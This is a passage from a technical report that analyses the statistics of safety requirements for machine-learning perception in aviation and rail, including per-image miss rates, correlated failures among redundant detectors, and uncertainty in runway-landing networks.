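False confirmations matter despite their low probability per window, because they can happen at any moment, whereas a sign can be missed only twice per flight. Ten minutes of taxiing contain 500 separate windows of 12 images. The 6-of-12 rule would therefore give about 0.0055 false warnings per taxi, 14 times the budget of 0.0004 per flight. Requiring 7 detections would reduce this to about 0.00025, which is still more than half of the budget. If false detections are anywhere near this common, they, rather than misses, could determine how many detections the rule should require.

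Pai also limits the share of misses within a window to 0.187, which is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. This allows at most 2 misses per window. A network with independent misses and p = 0.1 meets the requirement of 0.1 but would break this limit in 11% of windows. The limit makes more sense for monitoring, because if half the windows at one taxiway exceed it, something there is probably making the sign hard to see.

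### How 0.012 leads to 26,393 samples

Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in the test and a true miss probability of at most 0.124, and uses half of the difference as the tolerance for the test:

ε = 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012.

If the test rate is 0.1 and within ε of the true probability, the true probability is at most 0.112. The chance of a missing warning is then about 0.0001, half the objective.

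To find how many samples this takes, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the probability that an average of η independent samples, each between 0 and 1, is far from its true value:

P(|test rate − true probability| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ηε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for η gives

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

for δ = 0.001. Pai chooses this δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. That is an odd reason, because δ describes how far to trust the test and the objective describes how often a warning may fail. It does little harm here, since 99.9% is a demanding level of confidence.

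The tolerance matters more than δ because the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance. If Pai had set the requirement at 0.112 instead of 0.1, the tolerance, which is half of the remaining difference, would be 0.006 and the test would need about 105,600 samples. With a requirement of 0.05, it would need about 2,800. A developer who can build a better network therefore needs fewer test samples.

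Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so it requires more samples than necessary, as Pai notes. The normal approximation he mentions as an alternative would need about 6,800 samples for the same tolerance and confidence. The binomial bound from the stop-sign case needs even fewer, because the test only has to show that the miss probability is below 0.124. About 1,800 images with 180 misses would be enough to show this at 99.9% confidence (author's own calculations).

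All these numbers refer to independent samples. If the 12 images from one approach counted as independent, about 2,200 approaches would supply the 26,393 samples. If the 12 images together carried no more information than a single image, it would take 26,393 approaches.

### Images that fail together

Pai says that successive images are not independent. As with the stop signs, they show the same scene, which changes little in 1.2 seconds.

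Suppose that glare hides the sign in every image on 1 approach in 1,000. On the other approaches, the network misses the sign in each image independently, with probability 0.0991. (The example is the author's own.) The overall miss rate is

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0991 ≈ 0.1,

as Pai requires. On the approaches without glare, the binomial formula gives a 0.000047 chance of no warning. Over all approaches the chance is

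0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000047 ≈ 0.00105,

about five times the objective. The approaches with glare account for only 1% of the missed images but about 95% of the missing warnings. A per-image test would hardly register them.

According to the binomial formula, halving the miss probability from 0.124 to 0.062 makes a missing warning about 95 times rarer. But with the glare, the failure probability stays above 0.001 however good the network is. The images with glare don't contain the sign, so the remaining uncertainty is aleatory for this camera.

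Dependence between misses can raise the chance of no warning even without a complete loss of view. Suppose the miss probability varies between approaches with the light and the state of the sign, following a beta distribution (a standard choice for a quantity between 0 and 1) with mean 0.1. If its standard deviation is 0.03, the correlation between misses in the same approach is only 0.01, but the chance of no warning rises from 0.00005 to 0.00018. That uses up nearly all of the margin Pai gained by choosing 0.1 instead of 0.124. If the standard deviation is 0.095, the correlation is 0.1 and the chance of no warning is 0.008, which is 40 times the objective.

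Measuring the correlation between pairs of images is not enough either, because the warning's failure rate depends on how often seven or more misses fall in the same window, and the correlation does not determine that. In the glare example the correlation is about 0.009, slightly lower than in the first beta example, but the warning fails almost six times as often. The traffic-sign series of Groß and colleagues showed that such dependence occurs in practice.

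As with stop signs, the remedy is to count approaches instead of images. To show that the proportion of approaches without a warning is below 0.0002, the objective for a minor failure, the developer needs about 15,000 different approaches, all with a warning, for 95% confidence, or 34,500 for 99.9%. The objective for a major failure is 100 times stricter and would require 1.5 million approaches even at 95%, which is why engineers would like to argue from the error rate per image.

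### Is random behaviour the worst case?

Pai replies to the objection about independence that his model only sets requirements. He says engineers must verify a finished component by testing it on real image sequences, including the dependence between images, and not by using the model. One of his requirements is the 0.0002, so a component with the glare problem would fail verification. This defence is fair if the test includes enough approaches. But a developer might test the requirement of 0.1 on 26,393 images, find that the component passes, and wrongly treat the 0.0002 as proven by the formula.

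Pai also makes the stronger claim that requirements derived from random behaviour describe the worst case that is still tolerable, and that any component which meets them will also meet the safety objective. He reasons that the network is deterministic, so it is always right in the best case and always wrong in the worst, with random behaviour between the two.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the per-image requirement. A component can miss exactly 10% of images and behave much worse than a random one. On average, it has 1.2 misses in a window of 12, and a failure takes 7. If its misses always came in groups of seven, the warning would fail on 1.2/7, or 17%, of approaches. To guarantee the objective regardless of how the misses cluster, the miss probability per image would have to be at most

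0.0002 × 7/12 ≈ 0.00012.

The requirement of 0.1 is more than 800 times looser, and independence is what justifies the difference.

Dependence between errors can also help. A network that always misses the sign in the first four images, when the sign is still small, and always finds it in the next eight would never fail to warn, even though its error rate per image is one third. Random behaviour therefore falls between the best and worst cases, as Pai says, so assuming it does not give a safe limit on the probability of failing to warn.

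Pai uses the same phrase about the system's design. The camera, network and controller form a single chain without a backup, so each part needs a stricter error budget than it would with redundancy. This is reasonable for the budget of 0.0002, but it does not show how misses cluster within an approach.

A simple repair would be to give a complete loss of view its own event in the fault tree. Let g be the share of approaches on which no image shows the sign. Then

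P(no warning) = g + (1 − g) × (binomial result for the other approaches).

With p = 0.1 on the other approaches, the binomial result is 0.00005, so g can be as high as 0.00015, or about 1 approach in 6,700. If the test tolerance allows p to be as high as 0.112, g has to stay below about 1 in 10,500. (This calculation is the author's own.) Engineers could estimate g from the positions of the signs, the path of the sun and weather records. They would also have to remove the affected images from the test of p, or they would count the same glare twice.

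The repair would also fill a gap in Pai's assumptions. He assumes that the camera works normally and captures the scene faithfully. Glare that washes out the picture arguably violates this assumption, and if it does, the calculation omits the risk from glare.

### The earlier limit of 0.19

Dmitriev and colleagues had already derived a miss probability for this system in 2024. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution, required only 5 detections in the 12 images and obtained a limit of 0.19. He considers these choices weakly justified and notes that they acknowledged that the binomial distribution is more precise.

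With a miss probability of 0.19 and the 5-of-12 rule, the binomial formula gives a 0.0004 chance of no warning. This is twice the objective for one sign, though it equals the budget for a whole flight. The Poisson distribution does not obviously explain the higher limit. Modelling the number of misses in 12 images as Poisson gives a limit of about 0.13 under the same rule, so Dmitriev and colleagues must have set up the calculation differently (author's own arithmetic).

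Pai's version is better, mainly because readers can check every step from the objective to the miss probability. But the choice of distribution matters less than the dependence between images. Replacing 0.19 and 5-of-12 with 0.124 and 6-of-12 halves the chance of a missing warning if the images are independent. Glare on one approach in a thousand multiplies that chance by far more than two in either version.

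### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Dalla Corte's thesis, written with Leonardo's helicopter division, reproduces the parts on safety assessment. According to the concept paper, applicants should list the sources of uncertainty and classify each as aleatory or epistemic. They should minimise aleatory uncertainty as far as practical, assess its effects at system level and, where the assessment is quantitative, include it "in a way that does not compromise safety". They address epistemic uncertainty through the process for developing and testing the network.

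In the concept paper, EASA also says that performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode occurs, and that applicants should allow for the difference between errors in development data and errors in operation. Applicants should also take into account that these errors are averages. This matters in the glare example, where the average miss rate of 0.1 is acceptable but the failure rate is not. EASA advises designers who duplicate a function for reliability to check that the duplicates have uncorrelated errors. This advice is for separate items, but it applies equally to 12 successive images from one camera.

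None of this gives an engineer a numerical target. Pai points out that the concept paper does not explain how to derive a performance requirement from a safety objective, or which metric values are acceptable.

Dalla Corte tries to fill part of this gap from the other direction, by converting an error probability per output into a failure probability per flight hour. His example is a system that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. If the system produces N independent outputs an hour, each wrong with probability p, and a single wrong output causes a failure, the hourly probability is

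1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If it takes k wrong outputs in a row, he uses approximately (N/k) · pᵏ. A third formula covers m errors within a time window and has the same binomial sum as Pai's.

When errors come in runs, the first formula overestimates the probability of failure and the second can greatly underestimate it. For example, if a component produces ten outputs a second with p = 0.000001, and errors always come in runs of 100 (the author's own numbers), a run starts about 0.00036 times an hour. The first formula gives 0.035, about 100 times too high, because it treats each wrong output as a separate failure. If a failure takes ten errors in a row, every run still causes a failure, but the second formula gives a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁷. Assuming independence is therefore cautious for a system that fails on a single error, but far too optimistic for one that relies on several outputs agreeing.

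Dalla Corte calls his assumptions strong and presents the conversion only as a possible future development. He also doubts whether objectives written for random hardware failures suit AI. In his table of uncertainties, he classes the dependence between consecutive errors as aleatory and proposes a correlation analysis. The clustering may well come from the weather, but engineers can learn its strength from data, so the uncertainty about its strength is epistemic.

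A standard for the whole development process is still being developed. SAE International, a US standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019, and Pai's work has informed its discussions. SAE will call the document ARP6983, and EUROCAE will call it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming to publish the standard by the end of the year, but in August SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) moved the target to June 2026. The annual report that EUROCAE (2026) published that June still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's target date for a separate document of supporting information is 30 June 2027.

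In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and systems that operate with little or no human supervision. It is the last concept paper in the agency's current plan. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each domain of aviation.

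CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions several certification projects that began before the rules were final, among them a system that detects other air traffic. EASA thought it might certify that system in early 2026 and would keep it under continuous safety assessment in service. The same kind of monitoring would suit the runway-sign component. A fleet of 20 aircraft, each making three flights a day and passing two signs per flight, would complete 15,000 approaches to signs in about four months. If the component ran in shadow mode on those flights, the developer could check its answers against an airport map and count the missing warnings directly. The fleet would have to visit many airports in different seasons, though, because 15,000 approaches to the same few signs in summer would not be independent either.

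## Freight trains: redundant detectors and failures they share

Pai's runway-sign component is a single chain, so no second detector can catch a sign that its network misses. A common remedy is to install several detectors and let any one of them raise the alarm. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated the effect of this for a freight train with nobody on board, running at up to 120 km/h on open track. They assume that each detector misses 4% of obstacles and still arrive at a hazard rate about 300 times lower than the target. Nearly all of this improvement depends on the detectors missing obstacles independently.

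The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues accept one such failure per 10 million hours, which corresponds to safety integrity level 3 on the railways' four-level scale. They consider this strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

### Six channels and their voters

The design has three modules, each with one channel that uses a neural network and another that uses conventional image processing. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring. A voter compares the two channels' outputs and chooses the safer one, so the module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and reports the shorter distance if their distances differ.

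Another voter compares the three modules' outputs and brakes the train as soon as they differ. So unless a voter fails, an obstacle goes undetected only if all six channels miss it.

Gleirscher and colleagues call a module "2oo2" (two out of two) because the train may carry on only if both channels agree that the track is clear. Other engineers call the same arrangement "1oo2" because one channel is enough to trigger the safe action. In a majority vote, by contrast, the other channels could overrule the one that detected the obstacle.

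### The fault tree and the Markov model

The fault tree for one module has a branch for contradictory answers that the voter mishandles because of a transient fault, and another for simultaneous failures of both channels, caused by their sensors or image-processing programs. The tree lists fog, snow and sandstorms as possible causes of undetected sensor faults. It omits design errors in the voters, links and power supplies because Gleirscher and colleagues require software development to the highest integrity level and assume that this leaves no such errors.

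They calculate the module's failure probability with a continuous-time Markov chain, a model of a system that jumps between states at random moments, at rates that depend only on its current state. The state describes how far each channel has got (sensing, interpreting the image, sending the result or voting) and whether its current data indicate no obstacle, an obstacle or a degraded image.

When an image with an obstacle reaches the network, the chain moves to "obstacle" at rate (1 − p)λ and to "no obstacle" at rate pλ, where p is the miss probability and λ is the processing speed. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all routes that end in a wrong answer without an error flag. It treats the two miss probabilities as symbols, so an assessor can insert measured values later.

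The chain takes the wrong exit with probability p whatever the speed λ, and Gleirscher and colleagues find that sensor and voter faults hardly matter. A module's failure probability is therefore just the product of its two channels' miss probabilities. The product follows because the model draws each channel's miss separately, so the model assumes independence and cannot provide evidence for it.

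### From 4% to 3.4 in 10 billion

Gleirscher and colleagues assume a miss probability of 0.04 for every channel and two demands a day, where a demand is an obstacle or a degraded image. Then

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 for one module

0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ for all three modules

(2/24 per hour) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The final figure is correct, but the paper gives the hazard rate of a single module as 0.00006 per hour. The correct value is 0.0016 × 2/24, or about 0.00013. The printed figure roughly corresponds to one demand a day. The paper also states that a module's failure probability ranges from 0.0016 to 0.005 when the channels' miss probabilities range from 0.02 to 0.1, but multiplying the channels' probabilities gives a range of 0.0004 to 0.01. Neither error affects the conclusion, because the later steps only require a module's hazard rate to be below 0.0002 per hour.

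The 0.04 is an assumption, not a measurement of these detectors. In 2023, Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from published reports that neither kind of channel could yet get below 0.02. Under their formula, however, even channels that each missed 10% of obstacles would give a hazard rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which still meets the target. An assessor should be suspicious of a formula under which such poor detectors pass.

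### The coupon collector's test

A network might consistently overlook some kind of obstacle that its developers have not thought of. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for this that starts by sorting obstacle images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the network's output stays the same.

The test borrows from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to complete a set of coupons. Here the classes are the coupons, and the testers draw random images from a large database until every class has turned up. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

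E(X) = ∫ (1 − Π(1 − exp(−pᵢx))) dx, integrated from x = 0 to infinity.

For ten equally common classes, this is about 29 draws. (The numbers in this example are the author's own.)

Now suppose an eleventh class makes up 0.1% of obstacles and the network always misses it. Drawing every class at least once would then take about 1,000 draws on average, because the rarest class determines the wait. The testers calculate how many draws would almost certainly include an image from this class and extend the test to that number. If no such image appears, they conclude that the original set of classes was complete.

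Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this to counting misses in a random sample, because the sample would have to be very large to demonstrate a very small miss probability. But their test has the same problem. The probability that n random draws include no image from a class with a share of 0.001 is 0.999ⁿ, the same formula as for a stop-sign test without misses. Either method needs about 3,000 images to rule out such a class with 95% confidence, and more to rule out a rarer one. As with the stop signs, the database may also lack obstacles that fog hides completely.

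It is also unclear why the safety argument needs this test. Showing that a channel misses fewer than 4% of obstacles takes only a few thousand representative images if the channel is slightly better than that. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) continued the work on error estimates, but even a perfect estimate for each channel would not show how often six channels fail together.

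### Why separately built channels fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that developing programs independently does not make their failures independent. Of all the programs that different teams might write for the same task, a share θ(x) would fail on input x. This share measures how difficult the input is.

If two programs are separate random picks from this population, each fails on input x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs as they occur in operation gives

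P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The second step follows from the definition of variance. Independence would give the squared mean, and the variance of difficulty is the excess over it. This variance is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult.

The street-scene detector's misses followed the same formula, so its rate of missing two people in the same weather was 5.5 times the square of its average miss rate. The excess can be far larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, programs fail with an average probability of 0.0002, and no input makes more than 10% of them fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because their failures are correlated, it would take 17 programs to reach that rate.

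On the train, all six channels must miss, so the relevant average is E[θ⁶], which depends even more on the difficult inputs. Suppose that each channel has a 50% chance of missing one particular obstacle in every 1,000, such as a person in dark clothing against a dark bank. For the others, the miss probability is 0.0395, which keeps the average at 0.04. (The example is the author's own.)

| | All obstacles equally difficult | One difficult obstacle in 1,000 |
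|---|---|---|
| Module misses an obstacle | 0.0016 | 0.0018 |
| All six channels miss it | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazard rate per hour | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The hazard rate is now 13 times the target, although the correlation between the misses of any two channels is only 0.0055. Testing a module on 10,000 obstacles would produce about 18 misses instead of 16, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024), which concerns a proposed driverless light railway in Berlin, similarly warns that purely statistical performance measures may not reveal rare situations in which a function consistently does badly.

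The model treats all channels as picks from the same population. For two different kinds of channel, A and B, the probability that both fail is

pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB),

as Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain. The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are difficult for A are easy for B. This is the statistical case for combining a camera with radar. With two cameras side by side, fog is difficult for both channels, even if one uses a network and the other does not.

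### How few shared misses it takes

At two demands a day, a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows all three modules to miss together on at most 1.2 in a million demands. A single module misses 1,600 in a million. The system therefore exceeds its target if the other two modules also miss more than about 0.075% (1.2/1,600) of the demands that one module misses.

The table gives the number of dangerous failures per 10 million hours, for which the target is 1. It assumes that a fixed share of each module's misses has a cause that affects every module, while the remaining misses are independent. (The calculation is the author's own.)

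| Modules | No shared misses | 0.1% shared | 1% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,333 | 1,333 | 1,333 |
| Two | 2.1 | 3.5 | 15 |
| Three | 0.0034 | 1.3 | 13 |

If the modules share 1% of their misses, the third module reduces the hazard rate only from 15 to 13. Redundancy is still worthwhile, since three modules are then 100 times better than one, but the published calculation gives an improvement factor of about 390,000.

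Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that shared misses are rare enough would take about 2.5 million independent demands without a shared miss. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each meeting two demands a day, would need almost three and a half years to reach that number.

### The pixel test

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that independence needs evidence and propose a statistical test. For each test image, an algorithm produces one mask per channel, marking the pixels that were essential to that channel's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two masks are statistically independent by comparing how often combinations of values occur with how often they would occur if the values were unrelated. If the test finds a dependence, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. If not, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the two channels' misses are independent.

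Two channels that rely on different features can still fail together. One might recognise people by their heads and the other by their legs, but fog hides both.

The test would also tend to reject good detectors. An obstacle can be on the left of one image and on the right of the next, and channels that work properly will both use pixels near it. The masks are therefore dependent, because the position of one predicts the position of the other. They could be independent across such images only if at least one channel's mask did not depend on where the obstacle is.

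Comparing the misses themselves would be better, but it takes a lot of data. In the example with one difficult obstacle in 1,000, a chi-squared test at the usual 5% significance level needs about 260,000 obstacles for an 80% chance of detecting the dependence (the author's own estimate). A smaller test that finds no dependence is therefore weak evidence of independence. Testing pairs of channels is also not enough, as with the runway images, because the results don't determine how often all six channels fail together.

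### Fog that the sensors should report

Gleirscher and colleagues accept that bad weather is a common cause they cannot avoid. They reason that the sensors can detect it, because fog produces identical, shapeless successive images and snow or sand looks like white noise. They expect at least one of the two channels in a module to report the problem, which leads to an emergency stop. They therefore consider independence only for times without such weather.

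They give no probability that the expectation holds. Suppose fog hides the obstacle on 1% of demands, a figure invented for illustration. The fog check may then fail on at most about 1 in 8,300 of those demands, or these failures alone will exceed the target. Six channels also do not provide six independent checks, because they all look for the same signs in nearly the same view.

The check should work in dense fog, when the whole image is grey. In thinner fog, the rails just ahead of the train are still sharp and successive images differ, but a person 200 m away may not be visible. Darkness has a similar effect. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) cites German field experiments in which people typically detected a person on the track from 240 m away by day but less than 60 m at night. A camera could have the same difficulty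 even if its image does not look degraded.

### Measured correlations between networks

Gleirscher and colleagues do not report a measured correlation for their channels, so the best available evidence comes from other tasks. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared the errors of different models on house prices, images and text. All the correlations for house prices were positive, even between neural networks and a simple linear regression. The study also trained eight models, each without a different input variable, to examine how similar inputs lead to similar errors. A shared view of the track is an extreme case of similar inputs.

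*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied several hundred language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, which suggests that better networks may not solve the problem. These findings do not transfer directly to the train, because an obstacle detector can miss an obstacle only by reporting a clear track. Detectors that miss the same obstacle therefore always give the same wrong answer, and the safety assessment depends on how often several channels are wrong together.

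In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 9.5% of the questions wrongly, and all 15 were wrong on 1.6%. The models therefore all shared about 17% of the best model's errors (calculated for this report), more than 200 times the 0.075% that the train can tolerate. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. Legal questions are very different from obstacles on a track, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the 1.6%. The 17% is therefore not an estimate for trains, but it suggests that 0.075% is a very demanding assumption.

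Conventional programs also share errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which separately written versions of one program failed simultaneously significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Twenty-four versions failed at least once, and a few kinds of fault caused most of the simultaneous failures. The paper also cites later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions can improve reliability even when their failures are not independent.

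### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by making the second channel very simple. Their idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might plausibly argue that it has no design faults.

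Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is some demand on which it would fail. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which gives

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because B's imperfection is a property of the channel and does not vary between demands. Knowing that B has a fault therefore gives no information about whether the present demand is difficult for A.

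This step treats both probabilities as known. An assessor's beliefs about them can still be linked, for example because both teams may have worked from the same mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a shared fault defeats the whole system:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

With C = 10⁻⁵, pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and half of it comes from C. They think the true probability of a common-cause failure could be as low as 10⁻⁷ in a well-designed system. They choose 10⁻⁵ because C must also cover the links between the assessor's beliefs, and because UK nuclear guidance recommends this value as the limit for claims about common-cause failures.

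The freight-train claim is very ambitious by comparison. Its target is at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per demand, about an eighth of the nuclear limit. If an assessor applied that limit to the train, they would have to reject the design at two demands a day, however many channels it had.

They also describe a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo for assessors who have only confidence bounds. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.0001, the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸ with at least 85% confidence. In their phrase, assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Unlike the product of six miss rates, this result does not require the assessor's doubts about the two channels to be independent.

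A possibly perfect channel does not help if it relies on images that do not show the obstacle. Littlewood and Rushby apply the word "perfect" to the whole channel, not just its software, so a camera channel that cannot see through fog is certainly imperfect. Then pB = 1 and the bound is just pA, as it would be without the second channel. Engineers could instead prove that the software never misses an obstacle that is visible in the image, but they would then have to include invisible obstacles in C. Littlewood and Rushby also warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. They cite the 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor readings.

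A simple channel could help more by checking something other than the presence of an obstacle. For instance, it could use a route map to check whether the camera can see a signal mast at the train's braking distance, and slow the train if it cannot. This is the author's own suggestion. The check would detect many cases of missing information, so that the train could respond safely. It would not be perfect, because a tall mast can remain visible when a person in a dark coat does not. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, which is probably a more realistic aim than a perfect one for equipment that works outdoors.

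### The cost in false braking

Any of the six channels can stop the train, even when there is no obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues give no rate for false braking. In this report's own example, if each channel raised one false alarm per 100 hours, always at a different time from the others, the train would brake needlessly about every 17 hours, or 600,000 times for each dangerous miss that the target allows.

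Independence therefore reduces misses but increases false stops. If the six channels always raised their false alarms together, the train would stop needlessly only once per 100 hours.

Littlewood and Rushby include such failures in the total risk by multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by the harm it causes. Rare obstacles reduce the risk from misses but not the risk from false alarms, which can happen at any moment on an empty track. A false stop can also cause harm. If one in 600,000 led to a dangerous accident, for example because the load shifted, false braking alone would add as much risk as the target allows for all misses.

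A majority vote between modules would reduce false stops, but it would miss more obstacles. If two of the three modules had to report an obstacle before the train braked, the hazard rate with independent misses would be

(2/24) × (3 × 0.0016² − 2 × 0.0016³) ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

more than six times the target. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore need the rule that any module can stop the train, at least while each channel misses 4% of obstacles.

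### Railway standards

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the European railway standards alone are not enough to certify their design. They turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows for the errors that remain in a network after training but sets no numerical targets. They still use a rule from EN 50129 to argue that the system need not detect triple faults, although most of the faults involved would be missed detections by image-processing software rather than random hardware faults.

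The standards have changed only slightly since then. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, approved a new edition of EN 50129 in April 2026 (CENELEC, *Railway Application*, 2026). It is also amending EN 50716, which covers railway software. The draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), went out for comment the same month, with publication planned for April 2027. It adds guidance on machine learning but leaves the core requirements unchanged. According to the Estonian standards body EVS (2026), the guidance will acknowledge the potential of machine learning in areas that are not safety-critical. This will not help with obstacle detectors, which are safety-critical.

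The German research project safe.trAIn worked on methods and standards for AI-based perception in driverless regional trains. The engineering association VDE reports that the project led to two specifications, developed by experts from the rail sector, AI, industry and research.

A developer in the European Union can also seek approval without a machine-learning standard. As Tagiew and Balaji explain, Regulation 402/2013 allows three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable: following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Gleirscher and colleagues take the third approach. Tagiew and Balaji, who work at a research centre of the German Federal Railway Authority, favour comparing the system with a human driver, since experts generally regard an ordinary camera as similar to the human eye.

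This comparison could lead to a much less demanding target. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accident data from an undisclosed European region, in which drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% in all conditions. Many of the others were probably unavoidable because a train takes so long to stop. The drivers' own failure probability is therefore still unknown. Tagiew and Balaji have published 711 reactions by 43 drivers to coloured cubes on a simulated track, but the cleaned data don't include how many cubes the drivers missed.

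## Camera-based landing: position errors that a filter must average

The networks discussed so far report whether something is present. A camera-based landing system measures the aircraft's position relative to the runway, so its errors have a size in metres. A network finds points such as the four runway corners in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position. This position always has some error, which becomes dangerous when it exceeds what the landing can tolerate. Averaging the positions from many images reduces the error only if the images do not share the same error, much as redundant detectors on a train help only if they do not miss the same obstacles.

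Aviation engineers began working on this before most of the evidence existed. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes two joint projects by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. The first ended in March 2020 and used visual landing guidance to examine how performance guarantees for a network, supplemented by monitoring and filtering, would fit into a safety assessment. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft. It returned to filtering, including how to categorise a network's errors and measure their uncertainty, and to the problem of recognising inputs unlike the development data. The landing studies of 2025 and 2026 provide numbers for both problems.

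### A variance for every image

A landing network can predict a standard deviation σ for each runway corner as well as its position in the image. Nobody can label σ, because each image has one true corner position and no true spread. The network learns it through the loss function, the score that training tries to minimise. If the errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the usual choice is the negative log-likelihood:

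loss = r²/(2σ²) + ln σ.

Here r is the error in pixels along one image axis, and the formula leaves out a constant. The first term penalises a small σ when the error is large, and the second penalises a large σ. For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 at σ = 1, reaches its minimum of 1.19 at σ = 2, and rises to 1.51 at σ = 4. Over many similar images, the best σ² is the average squared error, so the network learns how large its errors usually are on images of that kind.

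In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained three networks this way. They used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation, all from LARD, a public dataset of runway images. The most accurate network had a mean error of 0.50 pixels. The one they used to study uncertainty had a mean error of 0.80 pixels and typically predicted a σ of about 1 pixel. Its predicted σ was well calibrated but slightly too small, and they suggest increasing every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use.

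The loss function printed in their paper lacks a factor of ½ in front of the logarithm of the variance. Minimising the printed version would make σ too small by a factor of √2, so engineers would have to increase it by 41%. Since an increase of 20% was enough, the omission is probably a misprint, but anyone who copies the formula will get an overconfident network.

In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) add predicted uncertainties to networks that are already trained. The Airbus method leaves the original corner predictions unchanged, which matters when a change could require recertification. The added part predicts a 2 × 2 covariance matrix for each point, so the uncertainty can be larger in one direction than in another. Errors are usually smaller on training images than in use, so they then rescale the uncertainties using separate images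 that represent the intended operation.

### From pixels to metres

The same pixel error causes a much larger position error when the aircraft is far away. If a runway of width W appears w pixels wide to a camera with a focal length of f pixels, its distance is

x = fW/w.

A small error Δw in the apparent width therefore changes the estimated distance by about x²/(fW) × Δw. For a 50 m wide runway and a focal length of 7,353 pixels, a 1-pixel error in the width changes the estimated distance by 2.7 m at 1 km and by 10.9 m at 2 km. A sideways shift of 1 pixel corresponds to only 0.14 m at 1 km and 0.27 m at 2 km. These figures are this report's own calculations, for a camera that a later study simulated. A camera can therefore measure the aircraft's sideways position much more accurately than its distance from the runway.

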